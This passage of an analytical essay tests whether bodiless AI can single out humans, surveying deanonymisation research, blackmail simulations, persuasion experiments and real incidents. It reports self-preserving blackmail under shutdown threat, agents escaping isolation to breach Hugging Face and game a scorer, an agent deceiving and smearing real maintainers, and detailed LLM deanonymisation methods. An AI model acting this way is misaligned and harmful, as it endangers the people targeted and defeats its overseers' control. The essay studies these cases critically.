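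The networks that succeed are the ones whose design makes them use motion, even though appearance alone is usually enough to classify ordinary videos. Embodiment can't explain the difference, because none of the networks has a body. Both papers acknowledge that the designers borrowed ideas from the human visual system. A defender could cite this in reply, but it would make human-like processing the requirement, and a program can have that. The networks still do worse than people on the noise films, and like ActPLD they choose from a list of human actions, so they don't show that software can tell a person from a dog by the dots alone.

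### Silhouettes, and people in ordinary video

Nobody seems to have published a point-light test of the general-purpose models released in 2026, so it is unknown whether the problem with tilted figures persists. The closest recent evidence is about object shapes and comes from *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), which tested 45 models, including Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, the models had to sort 80 filled silhouettes, with no colour or inner detail, into 16 kinds of object. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the human observers. Many models can therefore recognise objects without surface detail as long as the outline is intact, but a point-light display removes the outline too.

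People tend to make mistakes on the same pictures, and Athreya and Malladi also measured how far each model shared those mistakes. Only four of the 34 most accurate models matched people's errors about as closely as people match one another's, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched them most closely. The typical model among the other 30 also tended to fail where people fail, but its agreement with them was only about 78% as strong as the agreement between people. This suggests that many models use somewhat different visual cues from people. That is a problem for anyone who wants a model to stand in for human viewers, but it gives little support to premise 2, because a system that recognises people by an unusual method still recognises them.

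General models can tell roughly what someone is doing in ordinary video, but they miss the details. *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025) tested them on recordings of 51 stroke survivors and 29 healthy people. From a few frames, the models could classify the general activity and could detect, with moderate accuracy, whether someone was moving or grasping an object. But they couldn't reliably score how impaired a patient was, and their estimates of how much rehabilitation practice took place were about as accurate as a baseline that used no visual information. The estimates were better for healthy people and mildly impaired patients, and came within 25% of the true count for these groups.

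These models don't perform as well as a therapist would want, but they can tell what kind of activity a patient is doing. This contradicts the claim that an AI without a body cannot perceive humans at all.

### Finding one face among millions

Software is best at recognising faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition programs by having them search a large database for the person in a photograph. In 2019 it reported that, with good portrait photographs and a database of 12 million people, the best programs failed to rank the right person first in about one search in a thousand. Ageing, facial injuries and poor pictures caused most of these errors.

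That figure slightly overstates the programs' accuracy. A program always returns a top match, even when the person isn't in the database, so users need a similarity score that separates true matches from false ones. NIST found that in at least 5% of images the right person often came first, but with a score so low that a human had to decide. A stricter test counts a match only if its score passes a threshold. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that a program by the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people with the threshold set so that one in a thousand searches for someone outside the database produced a false match. That is very accurate, but a million searches for people outside the database would still produce about a thousand false matches.

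More recent numbers mostly come from companies that sell the programs. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* gives a miss rate of "just below 0.001 percent" for photographs from immigration lanes, searched against 1.6 million faces. This is about a hundred times lower than the other results and is probably a mistake for 0.1%. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it came first in NIST's latest tests with 12 million identities, and that it had cut its errors on a visa and border test by more than 40% since 2025. The announcement gives no error rate, so it shows that programs are still improving but not how accurate they are now.

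Identification is the hardest of the three tasks that "singling out" covers, and no human could memorise 12 million faces. The programs that identify people have no bodies, but they are specialised tools and depend on somebody having put the right photograph in the database. A face recogniser also does nothing with the name it finds. An AI agent might use the name, and it could send a photograph to such a program and read the reply just as it searches a mailbox. The agent would then have information that distinguishes one human from all others and could use it in its next step, which is all that functional perception requires.

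A defender can fairly say that a camera works much like an eye. If so, the success of face recognition is not evidence about whether a system that receives no images can perceive humans.

### What a model can learn about the senses from text

The program described earlier, in the comparison with people born blind, learned something about animals' appearance purely from which words occur near which others. Modern language models learn from far more text, but their knowledge is still uneven. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in Nature Human Behaviour compared how language models and people rate thousands of words. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. Others measured how strongly people experience a thing through a particular sense or with a particular part of the body. Models trained only on text matched the human ratings best on the non-sensory features,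 less well on the sensory ones, and worst on those to do with movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual features.

Someone who believes the body is important would predict this result, because text about a rose mentions love and gardens more often than it explains how to hold the stem. But a weaker match with human ratings doesn't mean the models have no information about the senses.

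A sentence can imply something about an object's appearance. For example, "the egg was in the frying pan" implies that the egg has been broken. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* found that multimodal models, which are trained on images as well as text, are sensitive to these implied features but can't fully account for how people respond to them. ViLT, an older model that processes words and images together, predicted people's responses to shape better than CLIP, which encodes them separately and was trained on vastly more data, so the way a model combines words and images can matter more than the amount of training data.

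It is less clear that these gaps affect a model's ability to pick out humans. A text-only model might have a poor idea of which muscles are used to kick a ball. But to work out that a person wrote a letter, it needs information about what people want, know and typically say, which is closer to what text conveys well.

### Whether text models and vision models end up alike

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that as AI models improve, their internal representations become more alike, even when one model learns from text and another from images. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They argued that text and images are both records of the same world, so a model that gets better at predicting either will come to represent the same underlying structure.

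Huh and colleagues tested whether vision models and language models represent the same things in similar ways. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared which items each model placed close together. For example, a vision model might place a photograph of a wedding near photographs of christenings and school reunions. If a language model that has never received an image places the wedding's caption near the captions of those same photographs, the two representations of the wedding agree. Better language models agreed more with vision models.

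The agreement was still low, with a best score of about 0.16 where 1 is perfect. The paper left open whether the shortfall was mostly noise or reflected real differences between the models. Part of the agreement may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the people who wrote the captions had already put into words what they found important in the images. People rarely mention the angle of somebody's elbow or the rhythm of a walk, but a point-light display depends on exactly these details. Models could therefore agree about weddings and christenings even if one of them had almost no information about how a body moves.

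If the hypothesis is right, a model that has only read about people will organise what it has learned about them much as a model that has seen them does, which would be a serious problem for premise 2. Disproving the hypothesis would give a defender of the premise only limited help, because a text model whose category of "human" has an unfamiliar internal structure can still sort humans from everything else. Similarly, 30 of the silhouette models named objects better than people did, while making somewhat different mistakes.

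### When only some routes fail

People with severe face blindness can't recognise a friend by the face, but they can still perceive people and can recognise the friend by voice, coat or walk. The AI models' failures are similarly limited. The models of 2025 got almost no information from a brief burst of dots, and a text-only model has weak information about touch and movement, but systems without bodies can still use photographs, ordinary video and writing about people. According to Premise 2, such a system "cannot" single out humans, which would be true only if all of these sources were inadequate.

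The failures in these tests could matter more for safety than for the argument about whether an AI without a body can perceive humans. For example, a model controlling a crane at night might swing the load into a worker because its poor camera shows him only as a few moving reflective patches on a jacket, which it doesn't recognise as a person. The same model might describe him well from a daylight photograph.

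## Experiments on identifying individuals from text and acting against them

A bodiless AI system learns about people mostly through writing. The invoice agent described earlier may never receive a photograph of the accounts manager, but it has the manager's emails. It can usually recognize that a person wrote them, because remarks such as a complaint about a slow commute rarely come from anything other than a person or another AI system. Identifying which person wrote a text is harder, especially when the writer has left out their name.

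### How clues narrow the candidates

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". The language model GPT-4 inferred that the user came from Melbourne, where hook turns are especially common.

Melbourne has about five million people, so this clue doesn't get far alone. Suppose the user's other comments suggest that she is a woman in her late forties who teaches in a school, grew up in Ireland and keeps bees. With made-up shares for each clue, the candidates shrink like this:

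| Clue | Share of people it fits | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Melbourne | | 5,000,000 |
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 2,500,000 |
| Aged 46 to 49 | 1 in 20 | 125,000 |
| Schoolteacher | 1 in 50 | 2,500 |
| Grew up in Ireland | 1 in 100 | 25 |
| Keeps bees | 1 in 250 | 0.1 |

The last figure is the number of people we would expect to fit every clue by chance. Since it is 0.1, there is roughly a 90% chance that nobody else in the city fits them all, even though each clue alone fits at least 20,000 people.

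Multiplying the shares like this assumes that the clues are independent. If three-quarters of schoolteachers are women, 3,750 candidates remain after the teaching clue instead of 2,500, and the final figure is 0.15. Some clues, such as growing up in Ireland and following Irish football, overlap so much that the second adds almost nothing. Even so, a few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, date of birth and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

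### Inferring personal details from Reddit posts

Staab and colleagues tested how well language models find such clues. They spent about 112 hours reading 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and noting what they revealed about eight personal attributes. Nine models then guessed the same attributes from the comments alone.

GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. It was right about sex 98% of the time, place of birth 93%, relationship status 92%, current location 86%, age 78%, occupation 72%, education 68% and income 63%. The researchers estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers. The human readers could also use search engines and see which forum each comment came from, which the models couldn't.

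"Correct" here means that GPT-4's answer matched the researchers' answer, which they had no way of checking with the users. If both answers came from taking a sarcastic comment literally, GPT-4's would still count as correct. The researchers also chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details, and they dropped any answer they weren't fairly sure of, so GPT-4's score would probably be lower for an average Reddit user.

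Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through commercial software that removes places, names, dates, ages and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. The software worked best on details that people had stated outright, where accuracy fell from 85% to 44%. On the details that human readers had found hardest, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%. Those percentages fit a group of just 13 answers, which would make the drop a single answer. The software seems to leave local slang and context in place.

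At these accuracies, using the guesses as strict filters, as in the Melbourne table, would often exclude the person being sought. If GPT-4's errors on sex, location, age and occupation were independent, it would get all four right only about 47% of the time (0.978 × 0.862 × 0.783 × 0.716). A method that compares whole descriptions and tolerates some mismatches should do better, especially when there are many details to compare. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a system that inferred an average of 86 attributes for each Reddit user.

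### Linking anonymous accounts to people

Lermen and colleagues took the next step of identifying the writer. They measured *recall*, the share of the people sought that a system correctly identifies, and *precision*, the share of its answers that are correct. A system that answers only when it has strong evidence will have high precision and low recall.

It would have been unethical to unmask users of Reddit or the technology forum Hacker News who wanted to stay anonymous, so the researchers mostly used people who had already made their identities public. They found 338 Hacker News users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent with web search a description of each user. The agent named 226 of them correctly, a recall of 67%. It named 25 wrongly, which made its precision 90%, and mostly gave no answer for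 the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

In a larger test, the system tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When set so that 99% of the matches it gave were correct, it found 45% of the accounts. An older statistical method, which compares fixed attributes such as employer and city, found 0.1%. Lermen and colleagues say that the models use the same clues a skilled human investigator would, but at a lower cost.

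People who link to their LinkedIn page on a forum are making little effort to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that they are easier to find. A more difficult test used only film reviews. The researchers split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users into two parts, posts in a large film forum and posts in smaller ones, and asked the system to match the halves. At 99% precision, it matched only 2.8% of users. Its success depended heavily on how much a person had written. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

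These tests also guaranteed that the person was somewhere in the pool. Suppose a system finds 45% of people who are in the pool, but also names somebody for 1% of accounts whose owner is not in it. Given 10,000 accounts of which only 100 have a match, it will name 45 people correctly and 99 wrongly, so more than two-thirds of the names will be wrong. Lermen and colleagues estimate that with a stricter setting, their method could still find about 9% of the people who are in the pool, with 90% of its answers correct, if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That would require the system to give a wrong name for only about one in a million of the other accounts. The researchers tested 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to measure an error that rare.

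One experiment did involve people who were supposed to be anonymous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the interviews, and it proposed names for 11. They judged nine of the names correct but couldn't fully verify them. They also cite research in which language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, so the method has limits even when there is plenty of text.

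The same person wrote both records that the system matches, so a letter sent to the name it finds would reach the writer of the forum posts. This is a reply to a defender of premise 2 who says that the system only matches one record to another and that a name is just more text. The argument might still apply to an AI that nobody gave any human writing, because the method depends on people having written about their own lives.

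### Whether a chatbot represents its user

People also reveal things about themselves when they talk to a chatbot, and researchers have looked for traces of this inside the model. They usually use a *probe*, a small program trained to predict some fact, such as the user's age group, from the model's internal numbers. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the model Llama-2-Chat-13B using thousands of artificial conversations. Their best probes predicted the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy, which they took as evidence that the model builds an internal picture of the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports probes that reached 100% accuracy.

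*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt Chen and colleagues' evidence. A simple program that used only counts of words and letter combinations in the same conversations did about as well as the probes, scoring 98% on age, the same as the probe, and 92% on gender, compared with the probe's 94%. We would therefore expect the probes to be accurate even if the model had only recorded the wording and drawn no conclusion about the user. This doesn't show that the model draws no such conclusions. Testing that would require conversations in which word and letter counts don't predict the user's age or gender.

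Even when a model holds information about someone, it may not use it. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers varied a gender-associated feature of writing style in more than a thousand requests, and also signed the requests with women's or men's names. Probes detected the style with over 97% accuracy, and the gender of the name with up to 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The style affected the models' replies, but the name had no effect. In the functional sense, then, the models perceived the style but not the gender of the name.

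### Blackmail in a simulated company

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, tested what AI models do with information that could ruin somebody. According to The Decoder, the researchers put 16 leading models from several companies into simulated firms, where each worked as an email agent with access to sensitive data and could send messages without human approval.

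In the best-known scenario, the model read in the firm's emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Nobody told it to do anything malicious. *Anthropic Made LLMs Choose Between Failing and Misbehaving, and They Blackmailed Executives*, a news summary, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote out their reasoning first. Grok 3 Beta wrote that the plan was "risky and unethical" but that the threat to its existence might justify it.

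To make the threat, a model had to work out that the man who ordered the shutdown was also the man having the affair, and that he would want to keep it secret. In a later rerun, the small model Gemma 3 12B posed as another employee and hinted at the affair by mentioning Kyle's wife by name. The models got all of this information from text. Kyle is fictional, so no model singled out a real person, but a real inbox could contain the same kind of information about a real executive.

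Lynch and colleagues varied whether the goal in the models' instructions conflicted with the company's new direction, and whether the models were threatened with replacement. They reported that the models didn't blackmail Kyle in a control version with neither the conflict nor the threat. If knowing about the affair had been enough to produce blackmail, the models should have blackmailed him in the control version too.

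*From 8B to Frontier*, a LessWrong post, made a similar comparison by rerunning the scenario on 22 models, usually 100 times in each condition. When small models faced the threat of replacement without a conflict over goals, they blackmailed Kyle in at most 1% of runs. A larger model, DeepSeek Chat, did so in 24% of runs under the threat alone and in 72% when there was also a conflict over goals.

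### The same emails with different instructions

The researchers also changed the models' instructions but not the emails. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in blackmail, with and without an added instruction not to jeopardise human safety. The figures for Gemma and Ministral come from *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, an earlier post by the same group.

| Model | No added instruction | Safety instruction |
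|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 9 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72 | 74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28 | 15 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing different models is risky because some may be unable to carry out blackmail. The writers think this is why Llama 3 8B never did it. Comparing the same model under different instructions avoids that problem. GPT-4.1 had the same abilities and the same facts about Kyle each time, but one added instruction cut its blackmail rate from 91% to 9%. Ministral 8B's rate rose from 18% to 68% when the instructions said that all strategies were acceptable. The instruction hardly mattered for some other models, including DeepSeek Chat, whose two scores are too close to tell apart.

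Blackmail rates vary widely among the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 stayed at or below 1% in every condition, including one in which they were told that no human would review their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also from 2026, blackmailed Kyle in 95% of runs. The Claude models in this group recognised the opportunity for blackmail in every run and didn't take it, so a lack of information can't explain their low rates.

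In another scenario, Kyle is trapped in an overheating server room and the model can cancel the call for emergency services. DeepSeek V3.2 cancelled it in all 100 runs. GPT-5.5 considered exploiting the situation in 68% of its responses but never did. Kimi K2.6, which blackmailed Kyle in 71% of runs, let him die in only 4%. A model's score on one kind of harm therefore does not reliably predict its score on another, though part of the difference may come from how each scenario was built.

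These results come from a forum post and haven't been peer reviewed. They also depend on GPT-4o's classification of which responses were harmful. But the differences between GPT-4.1's scores are much too large for a few misclassified responses to explain.

### The same scenarios after different training

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training instead of changing its instructions. They measured how often it misbehaved across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. Before the extra training, it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

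A less obvious kind of training worked equally well with far less data. It used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. These conversations look very different from the test, because the AI has no tools and nobody is threatening to replace it. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

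This training changed what the models did with the facts about the victim. As far as anyone has reported, the facts remained in the scenarios and the models read them as well as before. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter account of the same work, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, meaning it never blackmails anyone.

### Objections to the blackmail tests

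The scenario can be criticised as contrived, because a damaging secret about the one person who can switch the model off turns up in the inbox just before the shutdown. Anthropic has called these scenarios "exotic". The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card, a technical report, for Claude Haiku 4.5. In it, Anthropic declined to publish full results because the model had often said that it was being tested. The company suspected that the model also recognised the test when it didn't say so, and didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

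This objection makes both high and low scores harder to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues think older models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI character had a name other than Claude. If they are right, a 96% blackmail rate partly reflects the model's familiarity with science fiction. But a model that is acting out a story can still send threats to people if it has a working email account.

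A low blackmail rate might mean only that the model recognised the test. A commenter on *From 8B to Frontier* suggested this about Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had said in its responses that the scenario was a test. Later models may also have learned about the scenario from the many articles about it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a near-zero blackmail rate after training on imitations of the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the ones it had trained on. A score of zero is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that a model would never threaten a real person.

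The objections are a weaker defence of premise 2. A model that suspects it is being tested still has to work out who Kyle is and what he wants to hide. It has to understand the facts rather well to notice that they fit together too neatly.

### What the comparisons imply about knowing and acting

In these scenarios, what a model knew about a person did not by itself determine whether it acted against them, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. Given the same emails, a model might blackmail Kyle in nearly every run or in none, depending on its training, its instructions and the pressures on it.

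The safest models in the tests identified the victim and the opportunity to act against them, and then did something else. This offers some reassurance to someone who believes AI isn't a threat, but it doesn't support the argument that AI is safe because it can't perceive people. The results suggest that developers can influence this behavior through training, but also that their efforts can fail, as the scores of several 2026 models show.

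The comparisons are less informative about premise 3 because none of them removed the information while keeping the motive. A useful experiment would keep the planned shutdown but delete every email about Kyle's affair. A model couldn't then blackmail Kyle over the affair, but it might still forge an order from his boss or copy itself elsewhere. The results could show how much a model's choice of target depends on what it knows about each person.

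### Changing what people do through text

A threat works only if its target gives in, which the simulated executives couldn't do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on whether text from an AI changes what real people think and do. Each person chatted by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. The researchers compared the results with those from people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

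Three of the experiments concerned opinions about British policies. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by about 14 points more than the neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed about 8 points, even though they had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not clearly improve their results. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

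In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p compared with the neutral chat, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p. This result is the most relevant to the perception argument because people gave real money even though the model had no voice or face and could influence them only through text.

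However, the AI raised only an extra 14p for a popular charity, which does little to settle Munkittrick's doubt that an AI could trick enough people into handing over an economy. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and the researchers warn that other people may respond differently. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from about 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

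The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. People were bad at noticing when their partner had made something up.

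This makes the experiments better evidence about influence than about perception. The models had to converse with each person, but the researchers didn't separately test how much the models benefited from working out what that person was like. If the number of claims explains most of the effect, an AI could sway many people by text while knowing very little about any of them.

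## Incidents in which AI systems acted on real people

Everyone in the persuasion experiments had agreed to a conversation. In July 2026, an AI agent tried to persuade people who had not agreed to talk with it, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines what advanced AI models can do.

### A hacking test that reached real programmers

AISI was using *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which an agent has to solve a problem such as finding protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran seven models on two ranges, 122 times in all. They gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other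 two in a single run.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one series by a single agent. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows how it began. The agent searched the internet for words related to its task and found a public software project, which it apparently mistook for part of the test. It then tried to get malicious code into the project by looking up the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and writing to them under invented names. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for the code. SC Media identifies the person who gave the warning as Sinan Can Demir, 24, and reports that the agent tried to discredit him. A maintainer refused the code.

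The agent's only information about these people was text, such as web pages, code and comments. From this, it worked out who could approve the change and who was in the way. According to AISI's summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to delay the second account's comment by a few minutes so that it would look independent. That plan makes sense only for readers who notice timing and draw conclusions from it. The maintainers were a means to the agent's aim and Demir was an obstacle, so this was an attempt at targeted harm, even though the aim was only to solve the test.

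A defender of premise 2 can reply that the agent may not have known these were real people. AISI says it can't yet be certain how much the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, the website where programmers share code, was probably "genuinely real", but adds that the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test.

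If the agent thought the people were fictional, it was wrong about something important, but it still identified them, as did the models in the blackmail tests that suspected they were being tested. The mistake may also have made the agent more dangerous, since there is less reason to avoid harming a fictional person.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but the agent briefly gained access to an isolated computing environment where a member of the public, suspicious of the code, had opened it for inspection. According to AISI, the agent came close to succeeding in several cases, and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

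### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting library matplotlib, rejected a change submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because, according to PC Gamer, the task was open only to human contributors. Shambaugh had set it aside to give new programmers some practice. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up their own AI agents.

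The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. According to *When Bots Byte Back*, a newsletter article, the agent had looked into his coding history and personal information, and the post accused him of discrimination and speculated about his psychological motives. He says the post contained obvious factual errors.

The agent's information clearly picked out Shambaugh. It included his name, his role in the project and some of his past work, and the agent connected all of this with the decision to reject its code. Some of its information about him was wrong, but the post still attacked the right person. Shambaugh was an obstacle to getting the code accepted, and if the post was meant to shame him into accepting it, as he believes, he was also a means to that end.

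The agent's code stayed out of matplotlib, and the harm was mostly to Shambaugh's reputation. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked to the agent's post rather than to his own account. This is a rough measure because it covers only the comments he saw, but it suggests that the post persuaded some readers. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article.

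Shambaugh thinks he was unusually well prepared. He recognised the author as an AI agent, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and had hours that day to write a reply. Someone who mistook the author for an obsessive human might have feared for their physical safety.

### How far the agent acted alone

According to its activity record, the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was running by itself. The record is good evidence that a program produced the activity, but someone could have sent it a one-line instruction at any point.

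The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described a "social experiment" in which the agent would fix scientific software and blog about its work, with very little supervision. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the denials on either side suggest that a "not" is missing.

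The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It contained the phrase "scientific programming God" as a description of the agent and the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the "Don't stand down" line had appeared, so some of the aggression may have come from the agent's own revisions.

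Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without anyone directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI, or prompted it by hand in an ordinary chat. He supports the first explanation by citing the speed of the research and writing, the agent's later apology, and corrective guidance that seems to have come only afterwards. But the operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward and may have invented the whole account. Nobody outside has logs of what the operator told the agent. One reader of his blog suspected a human was playing a role, because the attack's tone was so unlike the agent's other posts.

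These odds are Shambaugh's own judgement, and he was the target. They seem reasonable, but they make it only probable that the agent acted independently. Premise 2 depends less on whether it did. His odds give a 95% chance that an AI agent wrote the post. If one did, software gathered information about a particular man and used it against him, regardless of who had the idea.

### The breach at Hugging Face

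The largest of the three incidents was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, most of which were meant to work separately and without internet access. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

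Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

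Many of the agents on the message board had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, which OpenAI hadn't planned, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. They had inferred from a research paper about the test that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject a solution reached by the wrong method. They broke into Hugging Face to look for other runs of the test that might reveal how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check.

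Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the agents had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate answer to steal. Under either explanation, the agents' aim did not involve people. METR found that whenever the agents wrote about altering the records of their own work, they aimed to fool the automatic scorer rather than a human reader.

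According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used login details belonging to Hugging Face users, ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took a private file from a user's account. A program can use login details, and so affect the owner, without having any information about them. The agents used the credentials as a means to their goal, but the users themselves were neither a target nor an obstacle.

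This is a real case of the untargeted harm that premise 4 leaves out, although the harm was to privacy and security, not to anyone's life. The harm wasn't caused by a failure to perceive people, however. METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of those that had been on the message board for several hours beforehand soon joined in anyway, because they expected the results to help other agents.

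The bodiless agents on the message board also told one another apart entirely from text. They chose names for themselves, sent requests to one another by name and kept track of who was doing which job. Some worked out which agents had the least to lose because their tasks were already failing, then recruited them and pressed them to run experiments that might ruin their remaining chances. This was easier than identifying people, because the other agents were on the same board and labelled their messages.

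### Whether the people in charge explain the incidents

A sceptic could argue that people set the tasks and supplied the access, so these incidents show human carelessness and very little about AI. In the AISI case, the strongest support for this view is the access the agents were given. Willison calls it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no hacking filters attacked real targets, and AISI agrees that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules.

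But these mistakes don't explain every case; in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and still broke the rules. Judging from the figures, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The comparison is rough, because the faulty prompts may not have been spread evenly across the models, but it suggests that the choice of model mattered as well as the access.

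In Shambaugh's case, the sceptic has a strong argument about responsibility. A person gave the agent its accounts, its blog and at least some of its combative personality, then told it to answer critics without asking first. Even if the agent wrote the attack unprompted, these choices made such an attack more likely. But if the operator's account is true, no person chose Shambaugh as the target. The agent attacked him because he had rejected its code.

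The sceptical reading fits the Hugging Face breach least well on access. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another, and had told them that only one method of solving each task would count. But it had also asked them to hack things, with some safeguards turned off, and had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also failed to act on several warnings. According to OpenAI's own report, its on-call staff traced unusual activity to ExploitGym in late June but advised that the run didn't need to stop. Even so, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the agents had pursued their goals in ways it didn't intend) as of security.

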